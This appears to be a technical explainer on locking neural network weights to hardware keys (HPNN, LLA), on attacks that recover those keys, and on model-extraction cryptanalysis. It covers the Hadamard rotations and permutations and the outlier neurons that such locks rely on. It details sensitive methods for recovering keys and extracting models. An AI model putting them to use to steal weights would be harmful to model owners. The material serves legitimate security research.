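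The full attack recovered every key bit in all 12 cases. The table lists the time and number of queries the attack took, along with the *fidelity* of learning alone, which is the share of key bits it recovered. The wrong-key accuracy is an average over 16 random keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Fidelity, learning alone | Full attack: seconds | Full attack: queries |
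|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 0.18 | 156 |
| Perceptron | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 0.25 | 252 |
| Perceptron | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 6.48 | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 7.49 | 1,262 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10.02 | 1,464 |
| ResNet18 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 256 | 17,296 |
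| ResNet18 | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 347 | 28,096 |
| ResNet18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 1,247 | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 954 | 12,864 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 1,445 | 18,912 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 6,705 | 95,808 |

The perceptron was the easiest target because it narrows at every step, from 784 inputs to 256 neurons and then 64. The direct test recovered all of its key bits. The query counts fit 60 plus three per key bit, which matches the three inputs in the worked example.

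The other three networks, LeNet, ResNet18 and the transformer, widen in places. Learning recovered nearly all of LeNet's key, and checking and correction recovered the rest. On ResNet18 and the transformer, learning alone got only about 55 to 59% of the bits right, where guessing would get 50%. The full attack spent most of its time checking and correcting those keys. Going from 128 to 196 bits raised the number of queries more than fourfold for ResNet18 and about fivefold for the transformer, though the slowest case still took less than two hours. Li and colleagues didn't test longer keys, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on keys of thousands of bits in networks of this kind.

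The small loss of accuracy with wrong keys may be a more serious problem for HPNN than the attack itself. With a random wrong key, ResNet18 lost at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy and the transformer at most 0.9, so a thief could have used either network without attacking the key. HPNN's designers had reported losses of more than 70%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a key of at most 196 bits affected only a small fraction of the neurons in these larger networks. That would also help explain why learning the key worked so poorly, since ordinary queries reveal little about a key bit that barely affects the output. The direct test avoids this problem by choosing inputs where only a single neuron's flip can change the output.

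The exact key would still be useful to the thief. Li and colleagues note that an exact copy of the model also lets an attacker develop misleading inputs on its own machine and then use them against a remote system running the same model.

### Genetic and gradient search

Learning the multipliers is an example of *gradient search*, which attackers can use on many kinds of lock. The attacker replaces each yes-or-no key bit with an adjustable number, such as the output of a tanh function, which varies smoothly between −1 and 1. The attacker can then calculate how a small change in each number would affect the error and adjust all the numbers at once. At the end, the attacker rounds them to bits.

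If the key reorders values instead of flipping signs, the attacker must find a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column. When Li and colleagues attacked their own LLA scheme, they filled each column with positive numbers that add up to 1, trained those numbers, and then set the largest in each column to 1 and the others to 0.

In the oracle-guided version of this attack, Li and colleagues minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the oracle's outputs and the locked model's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the oracle-less version, they minimised the model's error in predicting a dataset.

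*Genetic search*, which Goldstein and colleagues tried on their own lock, represents each candidate key as bits. An attacker with an oracle can score each key by how closely the locked model's outputs match the oracle's. To choose which keys to combine, the search can draw a few at random and keep the best, a method called tournament selection. Genetic search needs no gradients, so it works even when small changes in the key don't change the outputs smoothly, but it has to run the model to score each key.

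Both methods rely on each correct bit of the key improving the model's output a little, so that the search can build up the key gradually. Encrypting every weight under one master key should prevent this, because one wrong bit in the key decrypts the weights to nonsense. HPNN falls somewhere between these cases. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a carefully designed genetic attack had reached only low accuracy on networks locked with HPNN, and learning alone failed on their own two largest networks.

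### What the oracle's answers reveal

Cryptographers have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the attacker has no weights and must reconstruct a network from its outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the usual procedure for ReLU networks. The attacker first queries the network to find critical points, where a neuron switches between inactive and active. The change in the output's slope at each point reveals the neuron's weights and bias up to an unknown multiplying factor. The attacker can compensate for a positive factor in the next layer, but a negative one would make the reconstructed neuron active on the wrong side of its critical point, so the attacker has to work out the sign separately.

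An HPNN attacker already has the weights and biases, and each key bit is a missing sign. Li and colleagues' direct test closely resembles Freeze, a method from the extraction literature, and both fail when a layer is too wide. In 2020, the best extraction attack had to try every combination of signs in such a layer, or 2²⁵⁶ for 256 neurons.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed that obstacle with a technique they call the neuron wiggle. The attacker picks a movement that changes the target neuron a lot and the others much less, rather than trying to hold the others still. The attacker then compares how much the output changes when the movement is made in each of two opposite directions. The direction with the larger change is usually the neuron's active side. Because one comparison can mislead,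 the researchers combined results from 200 critical points. Given the rest of each neuron's parameters, they found all 2,048 signs in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. A wide layer therefore does not by itself protect a sign-flipping key, and an attacker on HPNN might use the wiggle where Li and colleagues resorted to learning.

How much the oracle reveals makes a large difference. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use a scale with five levels:

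1. the most likely label only;
2. that label and its probability;
3. the few most likely labels and their probabilities;
4. the probabilities of all labels;
5. the raw logits.

Logits are the easiest output to exploit, but replacing them with probabilities gives little protection. The conversion from logits to probabilities is smooth, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues could still detect the abrupt change where a neuron switches.

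Rounding is a more serious obstacle. According to Carlini and colleagues, the earlier attacks depended on logits with 64-bit precision, whereas AI chips often compute with 16 bits or fewer. A tiny movement of the input may then disappear in the rounding, and a larger one may switch other neurons. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, found a way to recover some of the lost accuracy by using all the outputs at once. If J₁ and J₂ are the matrices of slopes on either side of a critical point, then

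J₁ − J₂ = c rᵀ,

where r holds the neuron's weights, as seen from the input, and c says how strongly the neuron affects each output. Every output therefore provides another noisy measurement of the same r. Combining them improved the results most clearly with 32-bit numbers. A language model that returned logits for its whole vocabulary would provide tens of thousands of such measurements for each query.

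If an oracle returns only a label, the attacker can't see the critical points, because the label usually stays the same when one neuron switches. The attacker can see only the *decision boundary*, where the label changes from, say, "dog" to "car". Carlini and colleagues realised that this boundary is flat except for bends where neurons switch. They followed it from bend to bend and extracted the 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons.

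*Normal Alignment* (2026) presents a more accurate way to recover the signs from labels alone, with a running time that does not grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete extractions of networks with four and six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, but collecting the necessary points on the boundary still took a great many queries. Hiding the logits thus makes an attack much harder but does not rule it out. Li and colleagues did not test their HPNN attack with labels only.

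These attacks would need considerable changes to work on a language model. They change the input by tiny amounts, which is easy with a pixel's brightness but impossible with a word. A customer with its own chip might feed vectors straight into the first block, but the user of a cloud service could not. A text-only service also reveals at most one token at a time, often chosen partly at random, so it resembles a label-only oracle with added noise. Gradient and genetic search don't need tiny input changes because they only compare two models' responses to the same prompts. They can also work with text-only replies, though each reply provides less information.

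### Moving the key into the computing units

Li and colleagues concluded that HPNN, and any similar lock they could foresee, is insecure on deep neural networks. Li (2023) had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier version of the work, which appears in the doctoral dissertation *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods*.

Their experiments covered only sign flips, but they argue that the same approach would defeat the obvious variations. If the key multiplied a neuron's value by some number, the attacker could treat that as a change to the next layer's weights and look for its effects there. If the key altered a single weight or bias, it would move only one neuron's critical points, and the attacker could examine that neuron separately. Locking the convolutional layers would also have only local effects. In each case, the attacker could still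 divide the key into small pieces and solve them one at a time.

For the same reason, Li and colleagues proposed attaching the key bits to the accelerator's computing units instead of to individual neurons. Each unit handles many neurons in turn, so a key bit there could affect many values at once. They expected this to tie the bits more closely together and make wrong keys more harmful, but left designing such a lock to future research.

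## Which neurons must be locked to disable a large language model?

Wrong HPNN keys barely affected the larger image classifiers, and large language models tolerate even more interference. To lock such a model with a short key, the owner has to find the neurons it cannot work without.

### How much damage a large model tolerates

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, tested how much of a model is redundant by deleting entire transformer blocks. They gave each block a score based on how much it changed the direction of the token vectors passing through it:

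score = 1 − average cosine similarity between input and output vectors.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, so a block that hardly turns the vectors scores close to 0. Men and colleagues deleted the 10 lowest-scoring of the 40 blocks in Llama 2 13B, which removed about a quarter of its weights. The model kept about 92% of its average performance over 13 benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, its score fell from 55.0 to 52.2, though their detailed results list the second score as 54.7.

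But multiple-choice exams can miss serious damage. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The first few blocks and the last one mattered more than the middle and other late blocks.

Many individual weights are expendable too. *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that removes at least half the weights of models with up to 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

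The FFN neurons that LLA locks are often inactive. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that over 95% of the FFN neurons in OPT-175B are inactive during inference. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs zero, and swapping two zeros changes nothing. If 95% of the neurons output zero for some token and a wrong key swaps two at random, both will be zero about 90% of the time.

### A few very large numbers

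The exceptions to this tolerance are *outliers*, activations or weights far larger than their neighbours. They matter so much partly because each module in a transformer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so a very large number that enters the vector early stays there until a later module cancels it. Each position in this vector is called a *feature*.

Sun, Chen and colleagues studied the most extreme cases in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short text produced about 40,000 activations at each layer, of which at most four were massive. These always occurred in the same two features, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared after the second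 layer, and their values stayed nearly constant until the 30th.

Setting those four massive activations to zero after the second block cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their average values also did no harm, so they act as constants that the model depends on regardless of the prompt.

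*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced massive activations back to individual weights. In Llama 7B, a single *super weight* in an early down-projection connects neuron 7,003 to feature 3,968. Setting it to zero cut average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Each model in the study had at most six super weights, all in down-projections and mostly in early blocks.

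Li and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues as showing that six outliers matter more than "hundreds of thousands of normal weights". But Yu and colleagues tested 7,000 weights, and mention hundreds of thousands only as the size of the top 0.01%. The broader claim is still plausible, since SparseGPT removed billions of ordinary weights, although it adjusted the remaining ones to compensate.

Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight, then restored the massive activation by hand, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight therefore matters for other tokens as well, and an attacker who only added the missing constants would probably not fully repair a locked model.

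### How an FFN produces an outlier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these spikes arise in Llama and Qwen models, which have gated FFNs. For certain neurons, the weights in the gate and the up-projection are nearly parallel. A token vector that points in the same direction gets a large result from both, and the module multiplies the two results together. An unusually large weight in the down-projection then carries this product to an output feature. For such a feature k, the output is approximately

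yₖ ≈ λ (s · x)²,

where x is the token's vector after normalisation, s is the triggering direction and λ is a large constant. The output therefore grows with the square of the alignment between x and s.

The first token triggers this so reliably because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. The early attention modules therefore apply the same transformation to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced a spike when they came first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the trigger down further, to a single feature in the FFN's input whose position is fixed for each model.

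This explains why locking a few neurons can disable a model. If a wrong key gives a critical neuron's row of W_down an ordinary value, the spike shrinks or disappears, and the neuron adds its large value to the wrong features.

### LLA's selection procedure

To find these neurons, Li and colleagues work backwards from the FFN's output. The owner runs a batch of random samples through the model and calculates ȳᵢ, the average magnitude of each output feature i. The outlier features are those whose average exceeds a threshold τ times the mean over all features, μ_y:

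O_f = { i : ȳᵢ > τ μ_y }.

The tests used τ = 5, and Li and colleagues suggest a higher threshold for larger models. The owner then scores each neuron j by how strongly it feeds the outlier features:

sⱼ = ūⱼ × Σ |W_down(j, i)|, summed over every i in O_f.

Here ūⱼ is the average magnitude of neuron j's value after the activation function, and W_down(j, i) is the weight connecting neuron j to feature i. The neurons with the highest scores become the protected neurons.

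Suppose the mean over all of a model's features is 0.5, so the cutoff is 2.5. Only feature A, with an average of 40, and feature B, with an average of 6, exceed it. Three of the neurons have these values:

| Neuron | Average magnitude | Weight to A | Weight to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | −0.3 | 20 × 2.3 = 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |

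Neuron 2 is the most active and neuron 3 has the largest weights, but only neuron 1 has both a large value and large weights, so it contributes nearly all of feature A. If a wrong key gave its row a value of 0.1 instead of 20, that row's contribution to A would fall from 40 to 0.2.

A later experiment supports using activations as well as weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, and all five collapsed. Removing weights chosen by size alone from five other models had no measurable effect. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time. An owner should therefore not need special prompts to find the critical neurons.

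The length of the samples may matter, however. If ȳᵢ is an average over all tokens, a spike on the first token raises it less in a longer text. A feature that is 2,000 at one token and 0.2 at the others averages about 20 over 100 tokens but 0.7 over 4,000. If the mean over all features were 0.2, the cutoff would be 1, and the feature's average would exceed it only in the shorter samples.

Li and colleagues protected between 256 and 8,192 neurons, which in Minitron 4B is 3% to 89% of the FFN's 9,216 neurons. Careful selection matters most for short keys, since the largest lock covers most of the FFN. A wrong key might happen to leave the few critical neurons in place, which is one reason LLA mixes the protected neurons' values before shuffling them.

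### Why LLA locks the first block with outliers

Outliers tend to stay in the same features from one block to the next. If the owner locked the tenth block, the first nine would still run correctly without a key. An attacker could see which features contained outliers in those nine and use them as clues to the right order in the tenth. LLA therefore locks the first block in which outlier features appear.

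Another reason is that locking a middle block would barely change the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the values middle blocks add to these features are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes already there. When Li and colleagues tried locking a different block, wrong keys did little damage.

In three of the four test models, LLA locks the second block. In Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B, it locks the first. Outliers can arise later, as in the fourth block of Llama 2 13B and the seventh of Qwen3 8B, so the owner has to check each model. In Qwen2.5 7B, they arise in both the fourth and fifth blocks. LLA locks only one block, so in a model like this the other block might still produce part of the spike.

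### Models that do not depend on outliers

Some models have massive activations but work almost as well without them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives some of the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
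|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, and no clear sign that distinguishes the models that need their massive activations from those that don't. The size of the activations alone doesn't distinguish them, because some activations in the Gemma 3 family exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit format that many models use.

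Developers can also train models without large spikes. Attention divides a fixed total among the tokens, even when none of them is useful. Models learn to give the surplus to the first token, and massive activations help set that token apart. A *gate* that can turn down the output of attention modules makes this unnecessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that such a gate cut the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200, while perplexity stayed the same or improved slightly. Adding another normalisation step after each module cut the largest activation to 520.

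Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found the same effect in a 15-billion-parameter model at Alibaba. With gating, the peak activation, averaged over the layers, fell from 1,053 to 94, and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Gating also made training more stable, so developers have good reasons to adopt it that are unrelated to locking.

Not every redesign removes the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared in that channel. But this shows only that one change failed, and gating has succeeded in much larger models.

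If such designs become standard, LLA could be much less effective. It might still have some effect, because a feature needs only five times the average magnitude to count as an outlier for LLA, far less than a massive activation. A lock that shuffles most of an FFN may also damage a model that has no outliers. Li and colleagues tested only four models, all from the Minitron family, so their results aren't conclusive. An owner training a new model could keep the older design to make the model easier to lock, but would give up the benefits of gating.

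In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each block contains many smaller FFNs, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal. The owner would have to find those experts before choosing neurons within them. None of the four models used to test LLA was a mixture-of-experts model.

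Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLA is less effective on "tiny generative models where prominent outliers are absent", but don't say how small those models are. They expect it to work better on models larger than the ones they tested, because earlier research found more outlier features as models grew. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that those features, which are large across many tokens, did not overlap with the massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 13B. A model with more outlier features therefore doesn't necessarily have more massive activations. In the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 results above, the larger model depended far less on its massive activations than the smaller one.

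## How is the key hidden in weights that anyone can download?

LLA applies its key to the neurons that produce outliers, so even a short key can disrupt the model a lot. But if only a few neurons matter, an attacker only has to put those few back in order, so LLA blends the protected neurons' values together before shuffling them.

### Why a plain shuffle is not enough

If the owner only shuffled the protected neurons' rows of W_down, an attacker with an oracle could use a method that Li and colleagues describe. To find the critical neurons, the attacker silences each protected neuron in turn, or flips its sign, and measures how much the model's output changes. The attacker then tries every arrangement of the critical neurons and keeps the one that brings the outputs closest to the oracle's. The other neurons may still be in the wrong order, but they hardly affect the model.

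An attacker wouldn't have many arrangements to try, because LLA keeps the circuit small by shuffling neurons only within groups, normally of 16. Each critical neuron therefore has 16 possible positions, and five critical neurons in five different groups have 16⁵ possible arrangements, or about a million.

A wrong key might work by luck. Li and colleagues removed the blending step from their lock on Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B and tried 100 random keys. With some, the model still performed fairly well because they kept most of the critical neurons in their original positions. This is unsurprising, since a random shuffle of 16 neurons leaves any given neuron in place one time in 16.

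### Changing the weights but not the model

The blending must not alter the model's answers when the key is right. LLA achieves this with *orthogonal* matrices. A square matrix M is orthogonal if

M Mᵀ = I,

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M (its rows become columns) and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For any row of values x and weight matrix W, it follows that

x W = x (M Mᵀ) W = (x M)(Mᵀ W).

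The owner can therefore publish MᵀW instead of W. The output will then generally differ from the original unless the user multiplies x by M first. A matrix that shuffles values is orthogonal because its transpose puts them back in order. LLA combines three orthogonal matrices, called P, R and K.

**P gathers the protected neurons.** It moves them to positions 1 to n, where n is the number of protected neurons. It consists of n swaps,

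P = P₁ P₂ … Pₙ,

where Pⱼ exchanges the j-th protected neuron with the neuron at position j.

**R spreads out the outliers.** It acts only on the first n positions:

R = diag(H, I).

In this notation, H fills the upper-left corner, I fills the lower-right corner, and the rest is zero. H is a *randomised Hadamard matrix*. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1s and −1s, and the dot product of any two different rows is zero. The owner divides it by √n, which makes it orthogonal, and then multiplies each column by 1 or −1 at random. Hadamard matrices exist for every n that is a power of 2 and for many other sizes.

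Every entry of H is either 1/√n or −1/√n, so each protected neuron contributes equally to all n results, apart from the sign. If n is 2,048, a single activation of 2,000 becomes 2,048 values, each about 44 or −44.

**K shuffles the blended values.** It has the same form as R:

K = diag(G, I).

The matrix G represents the secret permutation π. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if π moves the value at position i to position j, and 0 otherwise. Because π shuffles values only within groups, G consists of small permutation matrices along its diagonal.

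### What the owner publishes and what the chip computes

The original FFN computes Y = σ(X W_up) W_down. With the three matrices added, it becomes

Y = σ(X W_up P) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down).

The activation function σ acts on each number separately, so reordering the neurons before or after it gives the same result. P can therefore move outside the brackets, and the matrices then cancel from the inside out, first K with Kᵀ, then R with Rᵀ, then P with Pᵀ. The output is the same as before, apart from rounding.

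The owner multiplies out the parts in brackets once, before publishing the model:

W̃_up = W_up P and W̃_down = Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down.

What remains for the chip to compute is

Y = σ(X W̃_up) R K W̃_down.

The owner can't merge R into W̃_up because R comes after a non-linear step. Suppose two neurons have the sums 3 and −3. ReLU turns them into (3, 0), and a two-neuron Hadamard rotation then gives about (2.1, 2.1). If the rotation came first, it would turn (3, −3) into about (0, 4.2), which ReLU would leave unchanged. *GyRot* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, also notes that rotations next to non-linear operations have to run while the model is in use.

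The owner also cannot multiply R and K together in advance, because publishing the product would reveal K. The accelerator computes R with its ordinary arithmetic, and a small switching network at the array's output applies K.

| Matrix | Merged into the published weights | Computed at run time | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P into W̃_up, Pᵀ into W̃_down | Nothing | Not needed to run the model |
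| R | Rᵀ into W̃_down | R, with ordinary arithmetic | No |
| K | Kᵀ into W̃_down | K, in the locking circuit | Yes |

The rotation adds little computation. With 2,048 protected neurons, multiplying by H directly takes about 4.2 million multiplications per token, roughly a thousandth of what a model with four billion weights already does. If the size n of a Hadamard matrix is a power of 2, as it is here, a faster method takes only about n log₂ n operations, or 22,528 in this case.

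Two of the four models that Li and colleagues tested have gated FFNs. The gate and the up-projection must list the neurons in the same order, so the owner merges P into both matrices and places R after the step that multiplies their outputs:

Y = (σ(X W_gate P) ⊙ (X W_up P)) R K W̃_down,

where ⊙ means number-by-number multiplication. W̃_down is the same as before.

### A four-neuron example

Suppose an FFN has four protected neurons and, for some token, only the first is active. Their values are (8, 0, 0, 0). The four-by-four Hadamard matrix, divided by √4 = 2, is

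½ ×

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the first row by the 8 gives (4, 4, 4, 4). If the owner's random signs are (1, −1, 1, 1), the rotated values are (4, −4, 4, 4).

W̃_down already contains the reverse rotation, which applies the signs again and multiplies by the same matrix. If the chip has the right key, each rotated value is paired with its own row, and the result is the same as giving the original four rows of W_down the values (8, 0, 0, 0). A wrong key leaves some values paired with the wrong rows.

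| Key | Rotated values, as paired with the rows | Equivalent values for the original rows |
|---|---|---|
| Right key | (4, −4, 4, 4) | (8, 0, 0, 0) |
| First two values swapped | (−4, 4, 4, 4) | (0, 0, −8, 0) |
| Last two values swapped | (4, −4, 4, 4) | (8, 0, 0, 0) |

Swapping the first two values removes the outlier from the first neuron and gives the third neuron, which should be inactive, a value of −8. If the first neuron's row contains the large weight that produces a spike, the spike disappears. In general, a chip that applies a wrong key K′ computes

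Y′ = σ(X W̃_up) R K′ Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down,

and the matrices cancel for every input only if K′ Kᵀ = I. An ordinary chip applies no shuffle at all, so for it K′ is simply I.

The attack on a plain shuffle no longer works as before. The attacker can still see that the first neuron is critical, but its value now depends equally on all four positions, so silencing any one lowers it from 8 to 6. In a full-sized lock with groups of 16, a random wrong key leaves a single outlier with about a sixteenth of its value on average. Without the rotation, one random key in 16 would leave the outlier intact.

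Swapping the last two values changes nothing for this input because both are 4, so the attacker can't tell from it whether those two positions are in the right order. Of the 24 possible orders, six put the −4 in the right place, and all six give the right output. If another input activated only the second neuron, just two of those six orders would still fit, and a further input that activated only the third would leave one. In a real model, however, the largest spikes come from the same few neurons in every prompt, so other prompts mostly give the attacker the same information, and the attacker has to learn the rest from much weaker signals.

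This ambiguity also helps the attacker. If a single outlier produces eight equal positive values and eight equal negative ones in a group of 16, then 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, of the group's possible orders preserve the outlier's contribution exactly. An attacker who finds any one of these orders in every group has restored that outlier, even if most of the key is wrong. The ordinary neurons' values would still be scrambled, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

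Li and colleagues expect the rotation to hinder gradient search too, because it makes the outliers' effects discrete. In the example, the outlier appears in each position as either 4 or −4, so nothing guides the search in ordering positions with the same value.

### Where the rotation comes from

LLA borrows its rotations from *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these have to cover an outlier a thousand times larger than its neighbours, the neighbours all round to zero. A rotation that spreads the outlier over many positions avoids this.

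*SliceGPT* (2024) showed that applying an orthogonal transformation to the output of one transformer component leaves the model's final output unchanged if the next component reverses it. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), QuIP# was the first method to use randomised Hadamard matrices in this way, for compressing weights.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to activations. It applies a Hadamard rotation just before the down-projection, in the same place as LLA, and merges the reverse rotation into W_down. Its 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on tasks given without examples. LLA in effect adds a secret shuffle between QuaRot's two steps.

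A rotation with random entries would also be orthogonal, but it would spread an outlier less evenly. *DFRot* (2024) compared the two kinds in 4-bit Llama models and found that randomised Hadamard matrices worked better. The difference disappeared when the researchers kept the tokens with massive activations at 16-bit precision, so it came from those activations, which are the ones LLA targets.

The size of the rotation matters more for a lock than for compression. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes rotating separate blocks of 16 or 32 values, which spreads outliers only within each block. If LLA rotated blocks that matched its groups of 16, each outlier would stay in one group, and the attacker could concentrate on that group. LLA's rotation instead covers all the protected neurons.

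Rotating a model's weights is now routine, and vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy* provides ready-made scripts for it. The public half of LLA is therefore easy to adopt, but attackers will also know it well.

### Counting the keys

The chip shuffles each group with a Beneš network, a standard arrangement of two-way switches that can put its inputs in any order. One key bit tells each switch either to pass its two values straight through or to swap them. For m values, where m is a power of 2, the network needs

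m log₂ m − m/2

switches. A group of 16 therefore needs 64 − 8 = 56 key bits, or 3.5 per neuron. With 2,048 protected neurons there are 128 such groups, which makes 7,168 bits in total.

There are fewer than 2⁷¹⁶⁸ effectively different keys because different switch settings can produce the same order. Sixteen values have 16! possible orders, or about 2⁴⁴·²⁵, while 56 switches have 2⁵⁶ settings, so each order results from about 3,400 settings on average. The 128 groups together allow about 2⁵⁶⁶⁴ distinct permutations.

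Larger groups would allow more permutations but need more switches, as these figures for 2,048 neurons show:

| Group size | Key bits per neuron | Total key bits | Distinct permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3,072 | about 2²³⁴⁸ |
| 16 | 3.5 | 7,168 | about 2⁵⁶⁶⁴ |
| 2,048 (one group) | 10.5 | 21,504 | about 2¹⁹⁵⁸⁰ |

Even the smallest of these numbers is too large for an attacker to try every permutation, but that alone doesn't make the lock secure. The SAT attack broke circuit locks without trying every key. The groups may be a weak point, because the down-projection sums a separate contribution from each one. If the attacker could check each group on its own, the search would shrink from 2⁵⁶⁶⁴ permutations to 128 × 16!, or about 2⁵¹.

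LLA makes such a check difficult because the attacker sees only the model's final output, after the later blocks have processed the sum of all the groups. But a partly correct key still has some effect. If an attacker ordered half the groups correctly and the rest at random, a single outlier would on average regain slightly more than half its value.

### What the attacker still sees

Everything outside the locked FFN is unchanged. Inside the FFN, the attacker can calculate every neuron's value, because W̃_up works without the key. The unprotected neurons are already paired with the right rows of W̃_down. The attacker can also tell from the size of H that the protected neurons are the first n.

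*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* warns that an informed attacker can detect and reverse simple transformations such as permutations and invertible matrices. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a defence must hold even if the attacker knows how it works. P and R therefore hide nothing themselves, and the lock's security depends entirely on K.

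Li and colleagues expect the random signs in R to add some protection by offsetting information that might leak through Kᵀ. This is doubtful because the attacker should be able to read the signs. The chip applies R as ordinary arithmetic, and the threat model gives the attacker all the model's parameters.

The attacker therefore has every row for the protected neurons, each a known blend of the original rows, and lacks only their order within each group. K moves whole rows without changing the numbers in them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in several other schemes, where shuffling or rescaling the columns of a weight matrix leaves their directions visible. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used such directions to match shuffled weights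 to those of a similar public model.

The locked rows may also contain clues to the key. Suppose that in the four-neuron example only the first neuron feeds a certain outlier feature, with a weight of 2. The rotation turns the four weights for that feature, (2, 0, 0, 0), into (1, −1, 1, 1), which the owner publishes in a secret order. The attacker can calculate the rotated values, (4, −4, 4, 4). Pairing the −4 with the −1 gives the right output, 16, while every other pairing gives 0. An attacker who expects a spike in that feature can therefore choose the right pairing without querying an oracle. In a real FFN, the other neurons' weights would obscure this pattern, perhaps enough to make it useless. Li and colleagues tested only attacks that search for the key by running the model, so their results don't show whether this attack would work.

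A related scheme suggests that a huge number of possible permutations may offer little protection. TransLinkGuard runs a model on an untrusted graphics chip while a trusted processor reorders the FFN's values using a secret permutation. In Llama 3 8B, the FFN has 14,336 neurons, which allows about 2¹⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰ orders. The trusted processor adds noise to the values to hide the permutation, but generating fresh noise every time is slow, so a practical version would combine a small, fixed set of noise vectors. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, simulated an attack on this version. They sent in zeros to learn what the noise looked like and built a filter to remove it. Then they sent in vectors containing a single 1 and saw where each 1 came out. Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes.

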